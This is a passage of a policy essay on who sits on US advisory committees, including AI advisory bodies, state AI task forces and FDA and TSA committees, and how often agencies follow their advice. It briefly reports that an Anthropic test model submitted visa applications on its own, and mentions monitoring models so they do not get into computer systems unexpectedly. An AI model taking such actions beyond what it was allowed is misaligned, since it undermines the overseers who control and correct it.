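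These examples are not a random sample, and Stade decided which interests each member served. Some of those judgements are debatable, since a rancher can still speak for a tribe. Stade also counted ten Alaskan councils as unbalanced because every member represented people who use fish and wildlife, and none represented conservation. But hunting and fishing rules most affect people who hunt and fish for their food, so a council can fail a test of balance because its members come from the affected public.

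Karty (2002), in *Closure and Capture in Federal Advisory Committees*, looked for capture more systematically by comparing committees' interest-group membership, closed meetings and who had authorised them. Committees created jointly by Congress and an agency again looked most open to capture, especially some at the Departments of Agriculture and Commerce. Karty warned that this might be peculiar to the previous six years, when the number of closed meetings had tripled. Having interest-group members and closed meetings gives a committee's members an opportunity for capture but does not prove that it happened.

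Long and Beierle (1999) were more positive in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act and Public Participation in Environmental Policy*, crediting FACA with limiting the unbalanced influence that special interests had exerted through committees. This is compatible with Stade's examples, because industry may have less influence than before 1972 and still dominate particular committees.

GAO's 2019 study gives a better picture of change over time. It sorted the members of 18 EPA committees by whether they worked in academia, consulting, industry, government, a non-governmental organisation or elsewhere, and also tracked their regions and turnover. Four of the 18 committees changed notably on at least one of these measures after January 2017, compared with the same period after January 2009. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *GAO Report on EPA's Science Advisory Panels* highlighted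 a sharp fall in the number of university researchers on key committees. In October 2017, EPA had barred holders of its research grants from serving.

The loss of researchers matters for the quality of scientific advice, but we can't infer from it whether people living with pollution gained or lost seats. The same policy called for more members from state, tribal and local governments, some of whom might be closer to those people than a professor is. Sorting members by employer can't settle the question, because a university lecturer with severe asthma counts as an academic and a refinery worker who lives beside the plant counts as industry.

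### How members rate their own committees

Committee members have a much better opinion of the system than its critics do. For its 1998 report, GAO sent questionnaires to a random sample of 900 members and received 607 usable replies. About 90 per cent agreed that their committee was fairly balanced, 85 per cent that it included a representative cross-section of people "directly interested in and affected by" the issues, and about 84 per cent that agencies considered its advice.

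The 85 per cent figure is limited evidence that affected people have seats, because GAO asked only people who already had seats and so could not hear from anyone an agency had overlooked. The question also combined interested and affected people, so a member could truthfully agree because the main companies were represented. Non-response is a less serious problem and probably doesn't account for the result, since about 57 per cent of the full sample would still have agreed even if everyone who failed to reply had disagreed.

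Members of committees other than grant review panels gave less favourable replies. About 13 per cent of them said an official had asked their committee for advice based on inadequate data or analysis, compared with 8 per cent of all members. Only 4 per cent of all members said an official had asked for advice contrary to the committee's consensus, but officials seldom need to ask for this if they have already chosen the members and the question.

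Karty's analysis of survey data found that balanced membership strongly improved committees' effectiveness. Karty's explanation is that officials find a balanced committee more credible and are less likely to dismiss its advice. An affected member might therefore have more influence alongside people who disagree with her than on a committee of allies. But a committee can be effective without helping the people it affects, so the result does not show that they got what they wanted.

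### From a seat to influence

Membership records are most useful for showing exclusion. If no tenant sits on a committee about tenant screening, tenants can reach it only through comments from outside the committee or through members who speak for them. Even when a tenant has a seat, the records cannot show whether the other three conditions for influence were met.

Even a member's conflict of interest does not predict what the committee will advise. Stade objected to scientists from BP and ConocoPhillips sitting on a panel about industrial development in northern Alaska. Yet environmentalists on the panel said these scientists had not pushed it towards obviously industry-friendly advice. They blamed the Interior Department's politics, which they said had kept the panel from doing much work.

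In April 1993, the Defense Advisory Committee on Women in the Services, one of Feinstein and Hemel's case studies, recommended that the military let women fly combat aircraft. Defense Secretary Les Aspin adopted the substance of its advice within days. But as a member of Congress he had opposed rules excluding women from combat, so he might well have done the same without the committee's recommendation.

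The committee may have had more influence by reporting what service members thought. Its members visited bases and talked to personnel and their families. When another panel proposed separating men and women during basic training, the committee reported that most service members wanted more integration. Defense Secretary William Cohen kept training integrated and cited that report. Some of the people affected by the decision may therefore have influenced it without holding a seat on the committee.

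Under George W. Bush, the Pentagon let the committee's charter lapse in 2002 and re-established the committee a month later. Its membership fell from about 35 to a maximum of 15, and its support staff from 30 to six. It had previously advised on anything to do with women in the services, but now it could address only subjects that defence officials specified. A comparison of the two membership lists would show the lost seats but not this new limit on the committee's agenda.

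## Who sits on bodies that advise on AI

Since 2018 the US government has set up several bodies to advise it on AI, and technology companies have held more seats than any other group on most of them. Some of the bodies also had members from unions and civil rights organisations. Judging by their jobs, none of the members were appointed for their personal experience of AI decisions, such as being refused a flat or having their family flagged for investigation.

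The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised on AI and defence from 2018 to 2021. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) covers AI as a whole. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security added an AI Safety and Security Board for power grids, airports and other critical infrastructure. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) deals with all of science, but AI is now the administration's first research priority.

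The table sorts members by their main employer when they joined. It counts a software trade association and a CIA-backed venture fund as industry, and a union's technology institute as civil society.

| Body | Members | Companies and investors | Universities and research institutes | Current or former officials | Civil society and unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Commission, 2018–2021 | 15 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
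| NAIAC at its founding, 2022 | 27 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Homeland Security board, 2024 | 22 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| PCAST, first Trump term | 13 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| PCAST under Biden | 28 | 9, including officials | 19 | Counted with companies | 0 |
| PCAST, March 2026 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### From the Security Commission to the science council

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Security Commission. Its other members included Safra Catz, then chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business; and senior AI researchers from Microsoft and Google. All four companies sold cloud computing that the Pentagon might buy. No member came from a union or a civil rights group. The commission's secrecy led to a lawsuit.

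NAIAC began with a broader membership. Amanda Ballantyne ran the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, and Trooper Sanders led a charity that helped people claim public benefits. They were probably the members closest to workers and claimants, but both were professional advocates.

The committee's current membership is harder to determine. NIST, the standards agency that supports the committee, asks readers of its web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* to email for a list of current members. In July 2026 the page listed no upcoming meetings. Anyone may nominate themselves, but the nomination letter must describe the candidate's "field of eminence" and come with a full CV. A tenant who knows screening software only from being rejected by it would struggle to describe such a field.

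The Homeland Security board included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, and of companies that might use AI in infrastructure, such as Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum. Five members came from civil society, including the leaders of two national civil rights organisations. Five such members can at least produce a dissent that is hard to dismiss as one person's view.

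PCAST's new membership has no such group. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) lists the first 13 appointees, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The only academic researcher was John Martinis, a physicist who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* put the corporate members' combined wealth at more than $900 billion. The President could name up to 11 more members, so the balance could change.

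Every President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) since 2001, apart from the two under Trump, had at least ten academic researchers. Critics of the 2026 appointments mostly objected to the shortage of scientists, and one biologist complained that the council had no biologists. But appointing more professors would not have brought in the people AI systems affect. Biden's PCAST had 19 academics and, by the same count, nobody from outside universities, industry and government. The White House promised that the 2026 council would consider what emerging technologies mean for "the American worker", but the members it appointed were executives and a physicist.

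Some executives have served presidents of both parties. Huang and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD sat on the Homeland Security board under Biden and joined PCAST under Trump. Catz has served on both the Security Commission and PCAST. Feinstein and Hemel found that committee members' politics tend to shift with the president. On AI, civil rights groups seem to have lost their seats because of this shift, while several of the companies kept theirs. With only a few bodies from two administrations to compare, this could easily be a coincidence.

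### The Federal Reserve's three advisers

In 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, set up a task force on productivity and jobs to study the effects of AI. *Democrats stump for labor representation on Fed's AI task force* (Bracken, 2026) lists its three members: Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI; Asha Sharma, the Microsoft executive who runs Xbox; and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave to do research at the Anthropic Institute.

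Six Democratic senators wrote to the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, in August. They objected that all three had "direct financial ties to the AI industry" and asked Warsh to add people without such ties who could speak for workers, and to do so before the task force made any recommendations. They argued that workers know first-hand how AI is changing daily tasks.

Warsh had already answered a similar complaint at a Senate hearing in July. He called it a "fair question" but said the three were among the smartest people he knew and would only make recommendations. He told the senators that the Fed had handed over "a bunch of thinking about this massive technology shock" but not the decision.

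This is a weak defence of the membership. If the task force's thinking matters, so does its membership, whether or not members have a vote, and if it doesn't, the Fed would lose little by adding a warehouse worker or a union economist. Warsh had also told a House committee in July that AI "hasn't displaced workers" so far. In Krishna and Morgan's model, someone with that view would learn more from an adviser inclined to disagree than from a third adviser with a stake in AI's success.

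The senators' argument has limits too. Financial ties do not determine a person's views, and an academic economist may well disagree with a venture capitalist about jobs. One worker could not represent both a translator who has lost clients to AI and a programmer whose output has doubled. The senators could also only ask for balance, because FACA, which requires it, exempts committees that advise the Federal Reserve.

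### The White House task force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on stronger internal controls and reviews of AI models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order, signed the same day, that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The task force Trump announced on 4 October is therefore called the Super Intelligence Force.

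Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs Trump's AI task force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House "AI czar". The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), so it must rely on the powers of its members' own agencies and on the companies' cooperation.

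The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. By the end of that period, on 12 February 2027, the task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

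It also commissioned a PCAST report on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". None of these topics clearly covers problems such as a wrong eviction record or a benefit cut off by software, although "accountability" could be read broadly enough to include them.

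PCAST's members have a large stake in that last heading. The accord's six signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Brin co-founded Google, Zuckerberg runs Meta and Huang runs Nvidia, so unless they step aside, leaders of half the signatories will be advising on how far the government should hold them to account. Staff at a federally funded research centre largely write PCAST's reports, which may reduce the members' influence over the text, but the members still have to approve it.

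According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the leaders divided up the work. Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the accord, and Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems. No new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting.

On 3 December the task force's leaders met the six companies and agreed on dates for commitments that the accord had left open. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work,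 as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The controls affect what models are allowed to do. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quoted the White House as wanting companies to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" so that the models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Under the agreed plan, each company writes its own standards, hires its own auditor and has its own board committee review the result. Companies might get an even larger role. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If they do, a seat on that organisation could give affected people more influence than a seat on any advisory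 committee.

### Whether FACA and the public can reach it

FACA exempts groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal officials. Nearly everyone on the task force is clearly such an official, but Sacks's status is uncertain. If he is a full member without a regular government job, the exemption fails and FACA's rules on balance, open meetings and records probably apply. If he has such a job, or only attends, the task force is exempt.

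Clayton's role adds another complication because FACA lets the Director of National Intelligence exempt a committee his office set up or uses, if he decides that national security requires it. The exemption may not apply here, because the task force reports to the President and his chief of staff.

The presence of company representatives on 3 December probably makes no difference. They agreed to commitments for their own companies and, as far as public accounts show, had no vote or veto over the task force's conclusions, so they would generally not count as members under FACA.

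Michael is already a defendant in a lawsuit over what FACA covers. In Project on Government Oversight's November 2026 complaint, *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), three watchdog groups challenge Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on the future of warfare whose announced members include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey. They allege that the panel met at least twice behind closed doors without following FACA. The Pentagon panel is the easier case for applying FACA because its outside advisers are clearly members.

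A group such as a tenants' union could ask to meet the federal AI task force. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) reported that the task force would coordinate the government's engagement with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, as well as with AI companies. Press accounts mention no seats for such groups, no public comment period and no obligation to reply to them. The companies, by contrast, had met the task force's leaders and had a list of agreed dates within two months of its launch.

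PCAST may offer a more formal route. Its members come from outside government, so FACA's provisions for open meetings and public comments should apply to its work on the risk report. The President's duty to respond to Congress should also apply if PCAST publishes the report. But subcommittees, which can meet in private, do most of PCAST's work, so they may have made the main choices before a full meeting takes comments.

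### State committees

States have been more active than Congress in passing AI laws, and many began by setting up a committee. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found AI committees set up by state legislatures or governors in 31 states. Eighteen had published at least one report. The researchers work on human–computer interaction and technology policy, and one is at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy organisation.

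The study counted outside contributors to New Jersey's task force in detail. Of the 35, 19 came from industry, including Microsoft and several start-ups, and 11 came from academia. Only three came from civic groups, and one of those had a government affiliation. The study does not categorise the remaining two contributors. The contributors were not members, so the count measures whom the task force heard from, not who had a vote. New Jersey's own report recommended that the state prioritise "underserved communities".

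Other states had a similar gap. Connecticut's group heard more than 20 speakers over seven meetings, all with some expertise in AI or its regulation, and proposed a permanent committee drawn from industry, academia and government. Kentucky's group heard from officials, Microsoft and Google. Wisconsin's group argued that workers should have "a seat at the table", and Washington's wanted broader public engagement. Across the 18 reports, Migineishvili and colleagues judged that industry had played the largest part, followed by government and academia, and that fewer labour and community groups had taken part.

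To see what the committees paid attention to, the researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed AI's benefits and its risks in each of nine areas. Together, the reports scored 30 out of 36 for the benefits of AI in government services and 21 for the risks. In health, the scores were 23 and 17. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture.

They then compared the risks in the reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that draws on 65 research documents. These are some of the larger differences, with one close match for comparison.

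| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
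| Worse performance for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |

The study cannot establish that industry kept awkward risks out of the reports, because it did not test whether states that heard from more companies wrote different reports. It gives a full breakdown only for New Jersey, and one state is not enough to show a trend.

The comparison is also uneven, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose the research documents because these set out to classify AI's risks. A state report may be five pages long and deal mostly with training civil servants, so it will name fewer risks. With only 18 reports, a single report moves a figure by more than five percentage points. The researchers also used a lenient test for identifying individual risks, and several of the 24 categories could have passed it by chance. Chance can hardly explain a gap as large as 48 per cent against zero, but the documents'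 different purposes might.

A committee's aims could explain both its guests and the contents of its report. Eleven of the 18 committees had economic growth among their aims, and ten wanted to improve government services. A governor who wants AI investment will probably invite companies and also ask for a report about opportunities. In that case, the report might have been much the same with different guests.

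Industry influence alone doesn't explain which risks the reports mentioned. Half the reports mentioned that AI works worse for some groups of people, about three times the share of research documents that did. That risk matters a great deal to benefit claimants and patients, and companies have little reason to draw attention to it. No report mentioned the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, though several leading AI companies discuss it openly. Industry influence better explains how the reports treated concentration of power, since large companies would gain from leaving that risk out.

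The study offers stronger evidence about how the reports treated solutions. They tended to present AI's spread as inevitable, and few discussed slowing or refusing it. People harmed by an AI system, or a union negotiating over one, might have raised that option. Migineishvili and colleagues also cite research finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. This is mildly encouraging, but legislators who already want to regulate AI are probably also more likely to set up a committee.

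### Canada and the European Union

Canada's prime minister launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence in October 2026 to advise on the country's AI strategy. The AI by All campaign soon objected to the council's membership in an open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*. The campaign described the members as researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, executives, public-sector leaders and experts in AI safety. It sorted them by sector and found nobody clearly designated to represent civil society, labour, disabled people or Indigenous peoples.

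The campaigners did this sorting themselves, and a member without a designated role may still know one of these communities well. But their demands go beyond a more varied membership to include Indigenous participation on a nation-to-nation basis, designed together with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments, and a permanent role for civil society. A permanent role would matter because the government had already held a 30-day national consultation in 2025, which the campaigners considered inadequate.

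The EU's AI Act provides for an advisory forum with members from industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia. The European Commission appoints them and must by law balance commercial with non-commercial interests, and small firms with larger ones. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights has a permanent seat. FACA requires only a fair balance of "points of view", so an official could claim that a committee of 12 executives is balanced because they disagree with one another. PCAST's 2026 membership would not meet the EU's standard.

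The forum is still not designed for affected people. The Commission must choose members from stakeholders with "recognised expertise" in AI, which probably excludes a patient whom software wrongly sent home, though a digital rights lawyer could qualify. The European rule protects affected people mainly through organisations that speak for them. This is more than most US bodies offer, but it depends on such organisations existing and having staff to spare.

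### The case for industry seats

AI companies have a good claim to be heard because they know things about their systems that nobody else does. A developer knows how it trained a model, which safeguards failed in testing and what a proposed control would cost. The White House task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and officials would presumably have struggled to work out why it did so without Anthropic's help. A committee with no one who understands such systems could easily recommend controls that do not work. Companies may also be more willing to follow rules they helped to write, which matters because the task force cannot compel them.

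That is a reason to get information from companies, but they can provide it without a vote, by testifying, answering written questions or handing over test results. Records that outsiders can check are also more useful than assurances from an adviser with a stake in the outcome, as the theory of cheap talk would predict. Chief executives don't always know the most, either. Three of the executives on PCAST have doctorates from MIT, but two of those three run nuclear energy companies. An engineer who has tested a model's safeguards would often be a better witness.

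Government can also develop its own expertise. Staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and safety could question companies' technical claims on a committee's behalf. This would work best if they were free to report what they found. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by PBS News, revealed in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

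Affected people also know things that companies do not. A nurse knows when colleagues have stopped checking an AI system's advice, and a claimant knows that the appeal number on the letter goes unanswered. Companies are practised at putting what they know into written submissions, but the nurse's knowledge may come out only when someone describes a proposed safeguard and she explains why nobody on a night shift would use it. She can do that only if she attends meetings while the committee is still deciding.

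## Statistics on how often agencies follow their committees

A nurse or benefit claimant gains little from a committee seat if officials disregard the committee's advice. The best figures on how often they follow it come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its committees usually vote on a specific question, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, so researchers can compare the vote with the agency's decision. The FDA has sided with its drug committees nearly nine times in ten, but much of that agreement would probably have occurred anyway.

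### What the FDA did after committees voted

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted on medical products. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation 22 per cent of the time. In three-quarters of these disagreements the agency was stricter than its advisers.

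According to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), the FDA was stricter than its committees after 23 per cent of favourable recommendations. The study's totals imply that it was more lenient after roughly 20 per cent of unfavourable ones. The agency therefore looks more cautious than its committees mainly because they favour most of the products they consider.

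Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, covered 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA acted in line with 262 (88 per cent) of the 298 votes they could compare with a clear decision. The table gives their results for new drugs. The later count leaves out eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug.

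| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed, one year after the vote | FDA agreed, by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| All votes | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

Whether the FDA looks stricter or more lenient than its advisers depends on when researchers stop counting. After one year, it had not approved 22 drugs that committees supported and had approved eight that they opposed. By November 2022, five of the supported drugs were still unapproved, and the FDA had approved 20 that committees opposed. Many of the late approvals came years after the vote, when there may have been new evidence, so they do not necessarily show the agency overruling its advisers. But it usually approved these drugs without asking the committee about any new evidence. It also approved two cancer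 drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before the arrival of trial results that its advisers had voted to wait for.

The FDA may follow safety advice less often, at least at first. RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, an article from a professional society for regulatory staff, gives more detail on the 2019 study. The FDA did not follow the advice from 13 of 27 meetings about safety measures, such as new warnings, and in 12 of those cases it had not taken a recommended measure within a year. Daval and colleagues found that the agency had followed 23 of 26 safety votes by November 2022. They studied only drugs, over a later period, but their longer follow-up probably explains some of the gap. Their study counts a warning added after three years as agreement, even though patients may have been harmed in the meantime.

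A newer study, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found 85 per cent agreement between the committees and the FDA across 88 meetings. Half the voting members were temporary. The majority view among temporary members matched the FDA's action 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for permanent members. A gap that size could easily be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence that the agency brings in people who agree with it.

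### Decisions that never reach a committee

The FDA now consults its committees much less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 55 per cent of the drugs approved in 2010 had gone to a committee, compared with 6 per cent in 2021. A committee can have little influence on decisions it isn't consulted about, even if the agency follows the advice it does request.

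An agency can also keep its agreement rate high by not consulting its committee when it expects the committee to disagree. In 2021 the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later the FDA authorised that dose without reconvening the committee, so there was no second vote for the authorisation to contradict.

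*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the FDA, interprets the agency's reluctance to reconvene committees as a way of managing its reputation. That is plausible, but meetings also take a lot of time and money, and the figures cannot distinguish between the two motives.

Votes may become rarer. Brennan (2023), in *No more FDA adcomm votes*, reported that the FDA's commissioner expected fewer of them, although the agency had cut meetings without a vote on a regulatory question from 14 in 2011 to one in 2021. There is a reasonable case for fewer votes, because a tally can hide members' doubts. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* looked at cancer specialists who found it hard to answer yes or no. Without a vote, though, officials have more freedom in how they interpret the committee's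 advice, and a patient on the committee who disagrees with the majority has no count to point to.

In Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), a researcher who had studied FDA hearings complained of a shift to ad hoc panels on the administration's "pet topics" and said their members had apparent intellectual conflicts of interest. If officials choose advisers who already share their views, agencies and their advisers should agree almost every time.

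### Why agreement is not influence

Suppose the FDA considers 100 drugs and would approve 80 of them without any advice. If a committee endorses the same 80 and opposes the other 20, and the agency goes ahead as planned, its decisions will match the committee's advice 100 per cent of the time even though the committee had no influence on them.

Suppose another committee endorses those 80 drugs and ten more, and persuades the agency to approve five of the ten. Uptake falls to 95 per cent, even though this committee changed five decisions and the first changed none.

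The real figures are open to the same doubt. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 162 of the 207 new drugs in the table, so a committee that always voted yes would have agreed with the agency on 78 per cent of them. The actual committees agreed with it on 88 per cent, only 10 percentage points more.

Daval and colleagues offer several explanations for the high agreement. Advisers may persuade the FDA or accurately predict what it was going to do. The agency may also set up the committee in a way that favours the decision it wants.

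Feinstein and Hemel describe a clear example of the last of these at another health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2002 a senior CDC scientist told reporters that the committee on childhood lead poisoning would probably recommend lowering the threshold for intervening, which was then 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of a child's blood. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, rejected three nominees whom CDC officials had proposed. He appointed a paediatrician who had testified for manufacturers in lead paint cases, and a blood specialist who acknowledged that someone from the lead industry had chosen his name.

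In 2005 the committee accepted that lower levels could harm children but advised against changing the threshold. It argued that if no level was safe, any new cut-off would be arbitrary, and that nobody had shown that intervening at lower levels worked. These were respectable arguments, and the government followed the advice. By 2012 Thompson's appointees had left, and the committee recommended a threshold of 5. The government followed that advice too. The committee had given opposite advice to two administrations, and each got roughly what it wanted, but a study of how often governments follow committee advice would count both cases as successes.

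### How researchers try to isolate influence

The cleanest test of whether committees influence agencies would be to send some drug applications to a committee at random and decide the rest without one. Agencies are unlikely to agree to this, so researchers look for patterns that would appear if committees persuaded agencies, but not if they merely approved what the agencies already planned to do.

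In data on drugs and medical devices from 1997 to 2006, Lavertu and Weimer (2011), in *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, found that the FDA was more likely to approve a drug when a larger share of the committee had voted for it. The FDA also approved both drugs and devices sooner after the meeting when the majority was larger. We would expect this if officials learned something from members' judgements.

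But a drug with excellent trial results should win a larger majority and faster approval even if officials ignore the committee. The same problem affects Daval and colleagues' finding that, among new drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote. The no votes may have caused some of the delay, but weak drugs would have taken longer anyway.

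Another difficulty is that agencies choose which applications to send to committees. If they send the hard cases, a simple comparison with other applications will make committees look slower and more negative than they are. Lavertu and Weimer therefore also studied the FDA's decision to consult, but for this they had data only on approved applications, so they could not tell whether the agency also used committees to share the blame for rejections.

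A stronger test of influence would look only at cases where the committee disagreed with the view FDA staff had written before the meeting. If the agency then moved towards the committee without new trial results, the committee's influence would be the most likely explanation. Eight drugs in the study by Daval and colleagues came close to such a test because committees voted on them twice. The committees voted no and then yes on six of them, and the FDA approved all eight after the second vote. The FDA may have been waiting for its advisers' consent, or new evidence may have persuaded both the committees and the agency.

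Expert committees probably have some influence at the FDA, though nobody can say how much. In 2021 the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after a committee voted almost unanimously against it. The drug reached the market, but the dispute damaged the agency's reputation, and officials who remember that may hesitate before overruling another panel.

### Whether patients' votes change anything

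Even if a committee's experts have influence, its patient representatives may not. The most direct evidence comes from Lavertu, Walters and Weimer's *Scientific expertise and the balance of political interests* (2012). They studied a committee that advises on which treatments should be covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Using votes from 2005 to 2009, they compared patient and consumer representatives with members appointed for their expertise.

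The representatives were generally more optimistic about treatments than the experts, but mostly on technical questions. On questions closer to whether Medicare should pay, the two groups gave nearly the same answers. Coverage decisions tended to follow the scientific experts' votes, and guest experts seemed to matter most when the committee was divided.

Lavertu and colleagues see this similarity in voting as a sign that experts' advice already reflects the range of interests at stake. If so, a patient loses little by having a sympathetic expert speak for her. But officials may have picked representatives who were comfortable with the experts' way of thinking. Or the questions may have depended so heavily on clinical evidence that nothing else a patient knew could affect her answer. Whatever the reason, representatives who vote like the experts will rarely change the result.

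Some voting members of FDA committees represent patients or consumers, but Daval and colleagues did not examine how they affected recommendations. Tied votes give a rough idea of how often a single member could have tipped the result. Only four of 219 votes on new drugs were tied, along with one vote on a new use for an existing drug, and the FDA approved four of the five drugs despite the ties. Counting only ties understates how often one member could have mattered, because a member could also have been decisive in a vote won by one.

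Far more patients speak at FDA meetings than vote at them. HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* reports on Leah Rand and colleagues' study of 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023. Patients and their relatives gave 48 per cent of the 1,481 testimonies, and most speakers wanted the drug approved.

Zhang and colleagues found no association between public speakers' statements and whether the FDA departed from its committee's advice. This is limited evidence that speakers lack influence, because if a patient's testimony persuades both the committee and the agency, the two will still agree and the study will not detect her influence.

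The people who testify also do not evenly represent those the decision affects. Patients who hope a drug will help them have a reason to travel to the meeting, but the people it will injure do not yet know who they are. If the manufacturer also funds their patient group, officials have to guess how enthusiastic the group would have been without the money. A hearing on an AI tool that reads scans could have the same problem, because patients waiting for a diagnosis would want it approved quickly, while those whose tumours it would miss would not know to object.

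### Airport security and family detention

Outside medicine, it is often harder to say what counts as following advice. GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) Data* covers committees' recommendations, but agencies report this information themselves and have reason to overstate how often they follow advice. Two committees at the Department of Homeland Security show how much the answer can vary.

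In January 2015 Jeh Johnson, who headed the Department of Homeland Security, asked the Aviation Security Advisory Committee how to stop airport workers from misusing their access to secure areas. In April the committee sent 28 recommendations to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the department's airport security agency. TSA said that summer, in a statement reposted by the transport workers' union SMART, that it fully agreed with 26 of them and partly agreed with the other two.

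TSA had completed only four of the 28 recommendations, or 14 per cent, although its response could be reported as 26 adopted, or 93 per cent. One of the four was a publicity campaign with a tip line. In March 2016 a Senate report on the *Airport Security Enhancement and Oversight Act* criticised TSA for being slow to carry out some of the advice. TSA's *Meeting Minutes* (2017) recorded 24 recommendations as complete by May 2017, or 86 per cent. The unfinished ones were harder. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2017), the advisory committee's chair called more random inspections of workers one of the centrepieces of the advisory committee's report, and TSA was still testing its system for them.

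The records are unusually good, possibly because Congress had just required TSA to respond. The *Aviation Security Stakeholder Participation Act of 2014* gives TSA 90 days to answer the recommendations in the committee's annual report, with a plan for those it accepts and reasons for those it rejects. The committee's influence is less clear, because Johnson had asked for help with a problem he already wanted to fix and TSA might have taken many of these steps anyway.

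Airport workers were the most affected. The recommendations would subject them to more random checks and lengthen the list of criminal offences for which they could lose their access. The Act reserves places for several kinds of union, including those of airline staff and security officers, and for businesses based at airports, but not for a union of airport shop workers.

The committee approved its advice unanimously, so any union members who took part approved it too. A protection for workers came instead from three senators, who amended an airport security bill in December 2015 to ensure that workers refused a security badge could apply for a waiver.

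Passengers also had a representative on the committee, but not every passenger group could attend its meetings. In May 2017 the president of FlyersRights asked to make a short statement to the committee. The meeting was closed, so TSA told him to submit it in writing. At that meeting, TSA asked the members, many of them from industry, which of its rules it should change or repeal.

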